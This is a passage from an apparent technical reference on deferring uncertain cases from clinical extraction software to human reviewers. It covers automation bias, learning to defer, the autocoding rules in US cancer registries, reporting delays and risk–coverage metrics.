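Suppose the software accepts 40% of reports at 98% accuracy, and reviewers handle the other 60% at 95% accuracy. Overall accuracy is 0.40 × 0.98 + 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.962, or 96.2%. If the reviewers are only 85% accurate, overall accuracy falls to 90.2%, although selective accuracy is still 98%.

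Review raises overall accuracy by the deferral rate multiplied by the difference between the reviewer's accuracy and the software's accuracy on the deferred cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 histology reports, the software was right on 140 of the 200 reports that scored below 0.90. A registrar who gets 97% of those 200 right raises overall accuracy from 92% to 97.4%. One who gets 85% right raises it to 95%, and one who gets 70% right leaves it at 92%.

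As in the cost rule, the reviewer's accuracy has to be measured on deferred cases, because a registrar's usual error rate is based largely on easy reports that the software would now accept. An experiment with wildlife photographs shows how large the difference can be. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used software to decide whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Individual volunteers had labelled 96.1% of the photographs correctly. The researchers then showed 198 people recruited online 80 photographs that the software had deferred. Without any message from the software, these participants got 58.4% right, and guessing would give 50%.

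Some of that drop has other causes. The participants were not the original volunteers, and the researchers had chosen the 80 photographs so that the software was wrong on half of them. The software was right on 57.7% of all deferred photographs, but adjusting for this difference raises the participants' accuracy only to about 60%. Participants also tended to fail on the same photographs as the software. They were right on 66.3% of those it had classified correctly and 50.5% of those it had got wrong. A registrar may do better, because registrars can often open other documents, while the participants had only the same photograph as the software.

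### Checking a draft

In most studies of human review, reviewers check every value, not only the deferred ones. Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, ran such a trial at Mount Sinai in New York, on patients with a median of 279 notes. Four clinicians (two residents, a fellow and a medical student) each reviewed the records of 20 patients, ten by hand and ten with a draft from MedGemma 3, an open language model. The screen showed the proposed value, a description of the field and a timeline of notes. One click opened the full note with the supporting passage highlighted.

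The median time per patient fell from 9.4 to 3.6 minutes, and accuracy rose from 68% (142 of 207 values) to 89% (185 of 207). Accuracy rose most for facts spread over several notes, probably because someone reading by hand may stop at the first plausible value. The time to find the date of diagnosis fell from 1.08 to 0.22 minutes, but the time to find smoking history, which is easy to find, did not clearly fall.

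The trial doesn't show how many of the model's errors the clinicians caught, because it compared clinicians with and without the draft but not with the model alone on the same 207 values. It is also weaker evidence about review because a single clinician set the reference labels and because, when the model missed a value, the reviewer had nothing on the screen to correct.

*OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)* reports all three figures for a tool that reads eye surgery charts:

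| Type of item | People alone | Software alone | People with the software's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, such as surgery dates | 88.7% | 96.5% | 98.9% |
| Advanced, such as complications after surgery | 78.9% | 92.6% | 95.6% |

Human review removed about 69% of the software's errors on basic items but only about 40% on advanced ones. If deferred cases resemble the advanced items, reviewers will leave many of the errors uncorrected.

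There is even less evidence for very short checks. Schwartz, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records*, collected pain and improvement scores for 26 patients with osteoarthritis. Collecting them by hand took about 30 minutes per patient, while using Microsoft Copilot took two to three minutes, plus a few seconds of checking. Copilot found one pain score that the human reviewers had missed, but its uncorrected output differed from their final answers on nine of 130 scores. The study therefore can't establish whether a check of a few seconds would have caught those differences.

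### An assumed correction rate

Researchers sometimes assume a result for human review without measuring it. In *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, Ali, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted 5,000 orthopaedic notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi into six categories. Their software deferred a note if its confidence was below 0.60, the note lacked evidence for the category, or the language looked unusual, for example because of mixed scripts.

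Without deferral, the software got about 1,425 notes wrong. With deferral, it accepted 72.3% of notes and got 84.4% of those right, which left about 564 errors. The other 861 errors went to review. Ali and colleagues assumed that reviewers would correct 70% of these, or about 603. They call this scenario hypothetical, and no clinician reviewed the notes.

The assumption also leaves out the roughly 524 deferred notes that the software had classified correctly, which a reviewer could change to something wrong. The formula for the whole process shows how much depends on the reviewers:

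| Assumed result of review | Errors corrected | Correct values made wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 861 | 0 | 88.7% |
| 70% of errors corrected, no new ones | 603 | 0 | 83.6% |
| 40% of errors corrected, 10% of correct values changed | 344 | 52 | 77.3% |
| No change | 0 | 0 | 71.5% |

Deferral removed a measured 60% of the errors from the accepted notes, but even this result may not carry over to other notes. The same classifier was 87.9% accurate on the full test set, and its accuracy should not fall to 71.5% on a random sample of 5,000 notes from that set.

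### Whether to show the suggested value

A registry can show the reviewer the software's answer or hide it. Showing it mainly saves time, though in long charts it can also point the reviewer to a passage they would have missed. *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* reports that machine suggestions sped up the marking of personal details in pathology reports, with little difference in quality. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarizes a meta-analysis of 52 studies of people working with AI in health care, which found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other.

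The reason to hide the software's answer from the reviewer is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, which built up the readers' trust. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The software's answer should be less misleading in a deferred case, because the reviewer knows that its confidence was low.

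Evidence from text is mixed. In *SemClinBr*, a project that labelled Portuguese clinical notes, automatic suggestions helped spread inconsistencies through the collection. *Digital Registrar* found almost no such effect on cancer pathology reports. Two pathologists edited a language model's draft codes, then coded 196 of the cases again without the draft. Their agreement hardly changed, though it should have fallen if the draft had led them both to the same answers. But they had seen the reports before and may have remembered some answers.

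Bondi and colleagues measured both the benefit and the harm on deferred cases. When the software was right, showing its answer raised participants' accuracy by 5.1 percentage points. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 8.7 points. Showing the answer therefore helps only if:

share right × 5.1 > share wrong × 8.7

Showing the reviewer the software's answer helps when the software is right on more than 63% of the deferred cases. In the histology example it is right on 70% of them, so showing the answer would help slightly. In the orthopaedic study it was right on only 38%, so it would do harm. The numbers will differ for pathology reports and trained registrars, but a registry can measure its own numbers by hiding the suggestion on a random half of deferred cases. It might find that suggestions help just below the threshold, where most are right, and hurt at the lowest scores.

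A system has options between showing the reviewer one answer and showing nothing. Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, propose that the machine supply guidance and leave the decision to the person. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024) applies a similar idea to clinical reports, using a language model that passes guidance to the reviewer with each deferred case. For a histology code, the guidance could be the two conflicting passages, without a proposed code.

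The software could also show a short list of possible codes, such as the sets that conformal prediction produces. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) cites a randomized trial in which people were more accurate with such sets than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. A list gives the reviewer no single answer to accept, but it can still mislead if the right code isn't on it.

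### Telling the reviewer why the case was deferred

In the wildlife experiment, people were most accurate, at 61.9%, when they knew that the software had deferred but did not see its answer. Their accuracy was 58.4% when they knew neither that it had deferred nor what its answer was. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult photograph.

A deferral notice can also mislead the reviewer. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a model estimated the likelihood of each. For one group of clinicians, the researchers hid all the wrong predictions and a few right ones,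 and showed "the model defers to you" in their place. The table gives the results for the conditions whose predictions were hidden from this group.

| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The predictions, mostly wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A notice of deferral | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions brought unnecessary treatments back to the usual level, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. The seven-point gap in overall accuracy between the first and last rows could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. Clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had all confirmed beforehand that it did not. Or the predictions still on the screen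 may have drawn their attention away from the hidden ones. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may also have contributed.

Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by two among those who had. This suggests training could help, although the two groups also differed in age and profession.

If the software fills in four fields on a coding form and leaves the grade blank, a registrar may take the blank to mean "not stated". Giving a specific reason for the blank, such as "two grades in this report", makes that mistake less likely and shows the registrar where to look. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* describes a similar approach to screening patients for trials. When a case is ambiguous, the system emails the investigator a list of the information it needs, then uses the reply to reclassify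 the patient. Its developers have tested it only on synthetic cases.

### Flagging parts of a document

Software can also keep its output and mark the doubtful parts. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this on language-model summaries, not on coded fields. CARE flags summary sentences that the source may not support, and source sentences that seem important but are missing from the summary.

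Flagging sentences that might be unsupported was far more selective than rejecting whole summaries. The researchers allowed an unsupported sentence to get through unmarked in at most 15% of documents. Across five sets of documents, meeting this limit required either rejecting 28% to 84% of summaries, depending on the documents and the rejection rule, or flagging 8% to 24% of sentences. One rejection rule sent a person up to 73% of the summaries that had no unsupported sentences.

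Omissions took much more work to catch. On long hospital records and scientific articles, CARE had to flag 62% to 72% of the source sentences, so the reviewer would still read most of the document.

Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, then completed 75 reviews, 37 with flags and 38 without. They highlighted important facts missing from the summary and edited it.

| | Without flags | With flags |
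|---|---|---|
| Omissions that the clinician highlighted or CARE flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions that the clinician highlighted | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The rise from 50.4% to 79.0% counts every omission that CARE flagged, even if the clinician ignored the flag. The clinicians' own detection rose by about ten points, which could be chance (p = 0.08). They highlighted only about half of the flagged sentences. Ignoring a flag was often reasonable, because fewer than one in five marked a true omission. In a GPT-5 check of 70 edited summaries, editing had reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points whether or not the clinician had seen flags. The flags put more of the missing facts in front of clinicians in the same time, but led to no measurable improvement in the finished summaries.

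For coded fields, the equivalent is to send one field to a reviewer and accept the rest. This saves less reading than one would expect from the number of accepted fields.

### Learning who should answer

Software and people make different kinds of mistakes, so sending the lowest-confidence cases to a person is not always the best way to divide the work. *Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026) compared three language models with a research assistant on 49 endometriosis ultrasound reports, each with 185 fields to fill in. The research assistant was right on 98.4% of fields and the best model on 86.0%.

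That model was 97.3% accurate on dates and 92.7% on numbers, but only 80.0% on free text and 77.3% on fields with fixed categories, where it had trouble with negation and clinical terms. About 85% of the fields had fixed categories, so the overall figure of 86.0% must come from a different calculation. The assistant rarely misunderstood a report. In a typical error, it read a nodule's three dimensions correctly but didn't enter them in three separate fields.

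Li and colleagues therefore recommend checking dates and measurements automatically and having a person review fields that need interpretation. Even on dates, the model was less accurate than the assistant was overall, so dividing the work this way would do more to save time than to reduce errors.

Methods known as learning to defer make this choice case by case. *Should I stay or should I show?* credits the idea to Madras and colleagues in 2018. The system learns where the reviewer is likely to be right, rather than only comparing the software's confidence with a fixed threshold. Suppose the software has an 80% chance of being right on each of two reports. The first has a clear diagnosis in an unusual layout, and a registrar would be right 97% of the time. The second has hedged wording and no other documents, and the registrar would be right 75% of the time. A threshold of 0.90 would send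 both reports to the registrar, for an average accuracy of 86%. Deferring only the first would give 88.5% with half the reviews.

When there are several reviewers, the system can also choose among them, for example by sending lymphoma reports to the registrar who codes them best. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) adds a limit on each person's cases per batch, such as a day's work, because a workload that balances over a month can still overload someone on a given day.

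These methods need cases that have the software's answer, the reviewer's answer and a trusted reference label. Few registries have enough of these cases to estimate one registrar's accuracy on each type of cancer. *L2D-Clinical* (2026) applies learned deferral to clinical text, but it sends difficult cases to a language model instead of a person, and it still lists the need for labelled data as a limitation.

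Reviewers' past answers may also be a poor guide to how they will answer deferred cases, because they usually gave those answers without any software involved. Jabbour and colleagues and Bondi and colleagues both found that people answer differently once they know the software has deferred. A working system also gets feedback only on deferred cases. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies systems that learn while in use, where the right answer becomes available only after an expert has reviewed the case. Such a system cannot learn from errors in the cases it accepted unless people also check a sample of those cases.

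### Queues, delay and fatigue

If the software defers more cases than staff can review, the backlog grows every day, but long delays start before that point. In the simplest model of a queue, with one reviewer and random arrivals and review times, the average time from arrival to completion is 1 ÷ (reviews possible per day − cases deferred per day). For a reviewer who can handle 80 reports in an eight-hour day:

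| Reports deferred per day | Average time to completion |
|---|---|
| 60 | 24 minutes |
| 72 | 1 hour |
| 76 | 2 hours |
| 79 | 8 hours |

Going from 76 to 79 reports a day increases the work by 4% but quadruples the average wait. Real queues can be worse, because laboratories may send reports in batches and reviewers take holidays. A day's delay hardly matters for annual cancer statistics, but it could matter for a patient who might join a trial.

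One response is to let the threshold depend on the length of the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* treats the cost of deferring a case as changing with the number already waiting. Under the earlier cost rule, if delay doubles the cost of a review from a tenth of the cost of an error to a fifth, the threshold falls from 0.87 to 0.77. Because the threshold then varies from week to week, the registry should record the one applied to each extracted value.

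*Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), which studies the moderation of online posts, warns that setting some reviewers aside to label training examples can waste their time when the number of posts fluctuates, and that keeping a separate queue for every type of post can make congestion worse.

Deferred cases also tend to take longer than average, so the share of reviewing time saved is smaller than the share of cases the software handles. Bondi and colleagues estimated that people would need 302 hours to check a month's 109,000 photographs, but at most three hours to check the 1% that the software deferred. The 302 hours are based on ten seconds per photograph, although the researchers estimated that easy ones take about one second. If each easy photograph takes one second, checking everything would take about 33 hours, and deferral would save about 90% of that time rather than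 99%.

Fatigue can make a stricter threshold counterproductive. Li and colleagues observed that repetitive checking tires people and leads to unnoticed copying errors, though they did not measure the effect. In the histology example, raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the reviews from 200 to 400. If the registrar stays 97% accurate, overall accuracy rises from 97.4% to 98.2%. If the extra work lowers the registrar's accuracy to 93%, overall accuracy falls to 96.6%.

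## Autocoding with deferral in US cancer registries

Since 2021, US cancer registries have used software that codes some pathology reports by itself and sends the rest to staff. The software comes from MOSSAIC (Modeling Outcomes using Surveillance data and Scalable AI for Cancer), a project of the National Cancer Institute and the Department of Energy's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The project calls coding without a person "autocoding". *Automated data collection in cancer care* surveys 15 registries in the UK and Europe that use automation, 11 of which automatically code tumour site and histology. The MOSSAIC documents are more useful here because they set out the rules for deferral.

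The National Cancer Institute's *NCI-DOE Tools* (2023), a set of workshop slides, describes the launch of autocoding in Georgia, Utah and Louisiana between May and August 2021. It then became the default for pathology reports in SEER's shared registry software. According to Hanson (2024), in *AI in Medicine*, the production model is a hierarchical self-attention network trained as an abstaining classifier, and its final predictions also depend on other reports on the same tumour.

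### One report's route through the software

Suppose the 1991 breast cancer report from the start of this reference arrived at a registry today. The National Cancer Institute's *Screening for Reportability* (2025), a chapter of the software's user manual, gives the current rules. A separate classifier, the kind of filter that Kentucky retrained, first decides whether the report concerns a cancer the registry must record. If not, the registry uses the report only to update its information about the patient.

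The extraction software then reads all the text and returns a value for each field, together with six true-or-false flags. One flag applies to the whole report and is true when the software has its highest level of confidence. The other five apply to site, subsite, histology, behaviour and laterality. The registry software uses them as follows:

1. If the report-wide flag is true, it accepts the values.
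2. If the report-wide flag is false but the flags for site, histology, behaviour and laterality are all true, it accepts most of these reports and sends a random sample to staff for quality control. The 2023 slides put the sample at 10%.
3. If any of those four flags is false, it fills in nothing and a person codes the report.

The software flags individual fields but defers whole reports. If it has high confidence that the tumour is malignant and in the left breast but low confidence in the histology, a registrar still has to code all four fields.

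Subsite is an exception, because the software can enter a less specific code instead of deferring. In the 1991 report, the quadrant of the breast appears only in the clinical history, which the software also reads. If its confidence in the quadrant is high enough, it enters C50.4, the upper outer quadrant. If its confidence is high enough only for the breast, it adds a 9 to C50 and enters C50.9, which means breast with no quadrant specified. A registrar would probably have found the quadrant, so in that case the registry gets a correct but less specific code. Without this fallback the software would have to defer many more reports, because subsite is one of the hardest fields. The fallback does not apply to seven groups of sites, including the liver, and those reports go to a person.

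Regardless of confidence, the software also defers a report if any value is not a valid code, and registries can require a person to code certain combinations of site and histology.

After a report is coded, the registry software compares its codes with the tumours already on file for that patient. In the 2023 workflow, a match required agreement on site, histology, laterality and dates. A report without a match is a possible new case, so if the software coded the wrong breast, the report could look like a second cancer.

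### Help with the reports that it defers

A registrar who opens a deferred report sees the text with keywords highlighted and a short list of the software's suggestions for each field. The list had two suggestions in 2023 and can have up to three according to the 2025 manual. For one lung report in the manual, the suggestions are C34.1, C34.3 and C34.9. The registrar can click on a suggestion to enter it. Each suggestion has a score, but according to the manual, the scores only rank the suggestions and are not probabilities, and all of the suggestions may be wrong. The National Cancer Institute gives no figures on how often registrars pick the wrong suggestion.

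The predictions also help registries sort reports before anyone opens them. At the 2023 workshop, registry staff described moving reports of probable uterine and ovarian cancers to the front of the queue for a study that needed to find newly diagnosed patients quickly. They also described giving trainees a run of reports from the same probable site, so that the trainees could learn one set of coding rules at a time. Neither use needs the exact code, so a prediction too uncertain to accept can still save time.

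The National Cancer Institute also planned to use rough predictions to link some deferred reports to tumours already on file. Many reports describe a tumour the registry already has, and for those, finding the right tumour may be enough. The software would look for a matching pathology number, a close date or the same broad cancer group, and only reports without a match would go to manual coding. Most registries chose a window of 10 or 30 days for the dates.

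Registrars' corrections reach the developers only twice a year, in packages of training data, and only from registries that have a data agreement with Oak Ridge. A hospital's new report template could therefore cause extra deferrals for months before the developers had examples to train on. The packages also need to distinguish codes that a person assigned from those the software assigned. If unchecked autocoded values were used as labels, the next version of the model would learn to repeat the current version's confident mistakes.

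### Checks on the accepted values

The manual gives an accuracy above 97% for reports whose report-wide flag is true, both for each field and for "all fields combined". The combined figure could be the share of reports with every field right, in which case fewer than 3% of these reports contain an error. It could also be an average over the four fields, in which case up to 12% could contain an error, because each field could be wrong on a different 3% of reports.

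The quality-control sample could show how accurate the software is on live reports, but the documented sample covers only the second route, where the four field flags are true and the report-wide flag is false. Suppose 10,000 reports a year take that route at one registry. Staff would check about 1,000, and if they found errors in 20, the estimated error rate would be 2%, give or take 0.9 percentage points. That estimate is precise enough to be useful, but it would not cover reports that take the first route, which is where the software's confident errors would be.

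The sampled reports also go to the ordinary manual screen. If that screen shows the software's predictions, as it does for deferred reports, reviewers may miss some of the errors because of automation bias. The documents that give MOSSAIC's autocoding rates include no results from these checks.

Federal oversight adds little evidence. *NCI-DOE Collaboration, MOSSAIC project*, an entry in the Department of Health and Human Services' public inventory of AI systems, classes the system as neither rights-impacting nor safety-impacting and reports that only "limited documentation" was available for review within the agency. The classification is reasonable when the codes are used for national statistics, but less obviously right when a study uses them to find patients to invite.

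### How many reports the software codes

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *New algorithm classifies US cancer reports 18× faster than traditional methods* reported the first published autocoding rate in February 2023. The National Cancer Institute reported a higher rate in a March 2024 presentation and set a goal of 50% by the end of that year. *PathLlama* (Krawczuk, Gounley and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest rate.

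| Date | Reports autocoded | Accuracy stated with the rate | Registries |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 17.5% | Confidence threshold of 97% | 13 |
| March 2024 | 23–27% | Over 98% | 19 |
| September 2024 | About 32% on one slide, 23–27% on another | Over 98% | 22 |
| 2025 | About 30% | – | – |

Both September figures are from Hanson's presentation. The slide with the lower one closely resembles the March slide, so 32% is probably the newer estimate. The 2025 figure may be the same estimate rounded down. On this evidence, the project missed its 50% goal by a wide margin, and the rate stopped rising after 2024. No rate for 2026 appears to be public.

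Histology probably explains much of the shortfall. When Peluso and colleagues tested classifiers for these registries, the software could accept a histology code for only 31.1% of reports at 97% accuracy. An autocoded report needs an accepted histology code, so a system of that quality can't autocode much more than 31% of reports, however well it does on the other fields.

The developers have tried several new models, and most of the improvement has been on rare cancers. In March 2024 the production model had a macro F1 of 0.33 on histology, compared with 0.37 for a language model trained on SEER reports and 0.41 for a model that processes phrases instead of single words. The language model's gain on micro F1, which gives more weight to common codes, was smaller, from 0.79 to 0.81. Krawczuk and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open language model, on SEER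 reports. Rare cancers make up so few reports that better results on them might hardly change the autocoding rate.

The project could also have reached 50% by lowering the threshold. Hanson notes that the abstention rate can be tuned to suit the user, so any autocoding goal needs a fixed accuracy. The figures in the table don't have one, since the 97% in the first row is a confidence threshold, while the 98% in later rows is a stated accuracy "across all data elements", which could again be an average over fields or the share of reports with no errors.

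### What the percentages are percentages of

An autocoding rate also depends on which reports the registry counts. Suppose that 1,000 reports arrive and the software codes 300 of them, for a rate of 30%. Of the rest, 200 have nothing to do with cancer and 100 are duplicates. If a filter removes the 200 first, the software still codes 300 reports, but the rate rises to 37.5%. If the registry also deletes the duplicates, the rate rises to 43%.

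Registries have been making changes of this kind. According to the National Cancer Institute's minutes of a December 2024 registry users' meeting, the filter for cancer-related reports was added to the registry software that spring. This was around the time of the March presentation and before the September one, so part of the rise to 32% could come from a smaller total. The filter was still letting through many irrelevant reports, and the software's developers were working to fix this.

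Other changes push the autocoding rate down. In April 2025, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Change Control Advisory Board (CCAB) Users Group Teleconference* (2025), the number of pathology reports was still growing as more registries and laboratories joined and several registries took in unfiltered reports. About 10–20% of manual tasks had two or more reports on the same specimen. A manual task can now include up to five such reports, which saves registrars time without affecting the autocoding rate.

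Hanson's slides also give a number of reports next to each rate, about 270,000 for 32% and about 230,000 for 23–27%. Dividing 270,000 by 32%, or 230,000 by 27%, gives a total of roughly 850,000 reports a year, which is also the number of new cancers that SEER records each year. The numbers may therefore be estimates that assume one report per cancer, although registries receive several.

### 46,000 hours or 14,000

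Oak Ridge National Laboratory estimated in February 2023 that the autocoding software saved 46,000 staff hours a year, but the National Cancer Institute's estimate in March 2024 was about 14,000. The later figure should have been higher, because by then six more registries were using the software and it was coding a larger share of reports.

The difference may come from using different totals. The trade magazine For The Record reported in 2023 that the 12 registries then using the software reviewed more than four million pathology reports a year. If the 17.5% applies to those four million, the software coded about 700,000 reports. The later estimate may instead use the 230,000 from Hanson's slides.

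| | February 2023 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours saved per year | 46,000 | 14,000 |
| Reports autocoded, by this reading | 700,000 | 230,000 |
| Minutes saved per report | 3.9 | 3.7 |

Both claims then work out to just under four minutes saved per report. This suggests that both were calculated by multiplying a number of reports by a similar assumed time, and that one used three times as many reports as the other. The explanation is inferred from published figures, and the project may have calculated the hours differently.

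Four minutes per report may also be too long. The ensemble study of SEER reports assumed two minutes of reading, which would cut the savings to about 23,000 and 7,700 hours. Autocoded reports are probably quicker to code by hand than the average report. Any estimate should also subtract the time staff spend on quality control and correcting errors in accepted codes.

Oak Ridge's claim that the software is 18 times as fast as a registrar doesn't help settle the matter. According to the same article, the software processes thousands of reports per second. If the factor of 18 referred to reading speed, a registrar would have to read more than a hundred reports per second, so it must refer to something else.

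Measuring how much time autocoding saves would require staff times with and without it. In April 2025 the National Cancer Institute asked interested registries to record how long their current pathology work took, so that it could compare those times with times after introducing new screens for manual coding. That comparison could show whether the new screens help, but not how much time autocoding had saved, because autocoding was already running when the measurements began. Because the number of reports is still growing, staff may also be as busy as before even if autocoding saves many hours.

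### From 22 months to 14

*Preliminary Cancer Incidence Rates and Trends, 2000-2022* (Chen, Feuer and Noone, 2024) reports that registries submit data on each year's diagnoses in February, 14 months after the year ends, and again in November, 22 months after it ends. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL research helps cut cancer pathology reporting time* reports that the time between a cancer diagnosis and the processing of the pathology report fell from 22 months to 14, which are the same figures as in the submission schedule. It quotes Hanson as saying that the extraction software played a critical role.

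Neither figure measures how long a pathology report waits. By the February 2024 submission, about 25 months had passed since a January 2022 diagnosis, even if the software had coded the report on the day it arrived. Seventeen registries had already made February submissions in earlier years, which gave them the record that the statistical method for February data needs.

The November submission is still the standard for official statistics. The National Cancer Institute's *Cancer Incidence Rates Adjusted for Reporting Delay* gives the example of cancers diagnosed in 2023, which entered the official data in November 2025 and became public in April 2026. The February data are less complete and are used for separate preliminary estimates, which give the public an earlier look at cancer trends. In July 2026 the institute published preliminary estimates for diagnoses up to 2024, warning that they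 may change and that the official statistics remain authoritative.

For diagnoses in 2021, Chen and colleagues estimated how far the eventual number of cases would exceed the number submitted:

| Registries | Shortfall in February 2023 | Shortfall in November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 12% | 3.4% |
| The 7 most complete | 9% | 3.1% |

Even a small shortfall in reported cases can reverse a trend. In the November data, the incidence of myeloma, a blood cancer, appeared to fall by 1.28% a year from 2017 to 2021, but after adjustment for cases not yet reported, it rose by 1.05% a year. The February data need a larger adjustment, and with all 17 registries the adjusted February and November rates differed by more than 5% on average. With only the seven most complete registries, 38 of the 42 February rates were within 2% of the November rates. The preliminary estimates therefore leave out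 registries with too many missing cases. The ten registries that qualified in February 2024 cover 12.9% of the US population, compared with 47.9% for all 22 SEER registries.

Autocoding could still have made early data more complete. The number of registries that were more than 95% complete rose from seven of 17 in February 2023 to ten in February 2024. But other changes may have caused this rise, such as more laboratories sending reports electronically. *Toward real-time reporting of cancer incidence* (Chen, Negoita and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan to shorten the reporting delay to two months by combining electronic reports, machine learning, changes to registry operations and statistical adjustment. Ding and colleagues list reduced reporting delays as an effect of machine learning in SEER, but it's impossible to tell how much each of these four changes contributed when they are made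 together.

Georgia, Utah and Louisiana started autocoding in 2021, and other registries joined over the next three years. Comparing registries over this period could show whether autocoding speeds up reporting. If it does, February completeness should have risen first in the earliest adopters, and by more than in registries that were still coding every report by hand.

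## Measuring and reporting deferral

A registry can get almost any deferral rate or selective accuracy by moving the threshold. In the example of 1,000 histology reports, the same software could defer 40% of reports and be 99% accurate on the rest, defer 20% and be 97.5% accurate, or defer 8% and be 95.2% accurate. A buyer therefore learns very little from a vendor who quotes only "99% accurate" or only "8% deferred".

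The deferral rate and the accuracy on the remaining reports are incomplete without the software's accuracy when it answers every time. Deferring 20% of reports to raise accuracy from 92% to 97.5% is useful, but software that is already 97.5% accurate would get the same two figures by deferring 20% of reports at random.

### A curve from ten cases

A risk–coverage curve shows the results for every threshold. To draw one, an analyst goes through the test cases from highest score to lowest and calculates the selective error (the "risk") after each one. The table shows these calculations for two invented systems. System A gets its first, ninth and tenth cases wrong, and system B gets its fifth through eighth wrong.

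| Cases accepted, out of ten | A: errors | A: selective error | B: errors | B: selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | 1 | 17% | 2 | 33% |
| 7 | 1 | 14% | 3 | 43% |
| 8 | 1 | 13% | 4 | 50% |
| 9 | 2 | 22% | 4 | 44% |
| 10 | 3 | 30% | 4 | 40% |
| Average | | 32.4% | | 23.1% |

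Researchers usually reduce the curve to the area under it, or AURC. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) shows that this is the average of the selective errors, so the last row gives the AURC of each system. Lower is better, and B has the lower AURC even though it makes four errors and A makes three. B is also no better than A at ranking right answers above wrong ones, since the AUC, the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, is two-thirds for both systems.

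*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) traces this problem to the weight AURC gives to confident errors. An error at the top of the ranking counts at every threshold, and counts most when the system accepts few cases. A's first error contributes 29.3 of its 32.4 points. In a test of 1,000 cases, an error at the top adds about 11 times as much to AURC as an error in the middle.

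Their replacement, AUGRC, averages a different quantity: accepted errors as a share of all cases, including the deferred ones. For A this share is 10% in the first eight rows, then 20% and 30%, for an average of 13%. For B the average is 18%, so A now wins. An error at the top counts only twice as much as one in the middle. In large tests, AUGRC follows a simple formula:

AUGRC = (1 − AUC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²

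Here a is the accuracy without deferral. Raising either a or the AUC while holding the other fixed always lowers the AUGRC, but does not always lower the AURC.

The choice of measure often changes which method looks best. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, and the top three differed between AURC and AUGRC on five of them. In one case, AURC favoured the method with lower accuracy and worse ranking because the other method had made a few very confident errors. The misclassified images were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC had partly penalized the better method for mistakes in the reference labels.

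### Choosing a point on the curve

A registry cannot tell from either area which system to install, because the better one depends on how many cases its staff can review. If they can review six cases in ten, B is better because it makes no errors in the four accepted cases, while A makes one. If they can review only two in ten, A is better because it makes one error in the eight accepted cases, while B makes four.

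An area under a curve averages over many thresholds, including some that the registry would never use. AURC, for example, is the selective error that a registry could expect if it picked its coverage uniformly at random. Traub and colleagues recommend areas for developing and comparing methods, when the threshold users will want is still unknown, and a single operating point for a particular application.

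A registry with a 97% accuracy target needs to know how many reports each system can accept at that accuracy. A registry with a fixed number of staff needs to know each system's error rate on the reports it accepts when it defers as many as the staff can review. Results for a slightly stricter and a slightly looser threshold also help, because they show how many extra reviews it would take to prevent one more error.

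### When the reference label is wrong

All these figures treat the reference labels as correct. *Leveraging large language models for structured information extraction from pathology reports* illustrates how wrong that assumption can be. A trained annotator and GPT-4o each extracted 51 features from 83 breast cancer reports, for a total of 4,232 values, and disagreed on 348 of them. A physician who didn't know the source of each answer sided with GPT-4o 184 times (52.9%), with the annotator 154 times (44.3%) and with neither ten times.

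Measured against the physician's labels, GPT-4o scored 96.1% and the annotator scored 95.4%. If the researchers had used the annotator's values as the reference instead, GPT-4o would have scored 91.8%, and more than half of its apparent errors would have been the annotator's mistakes.

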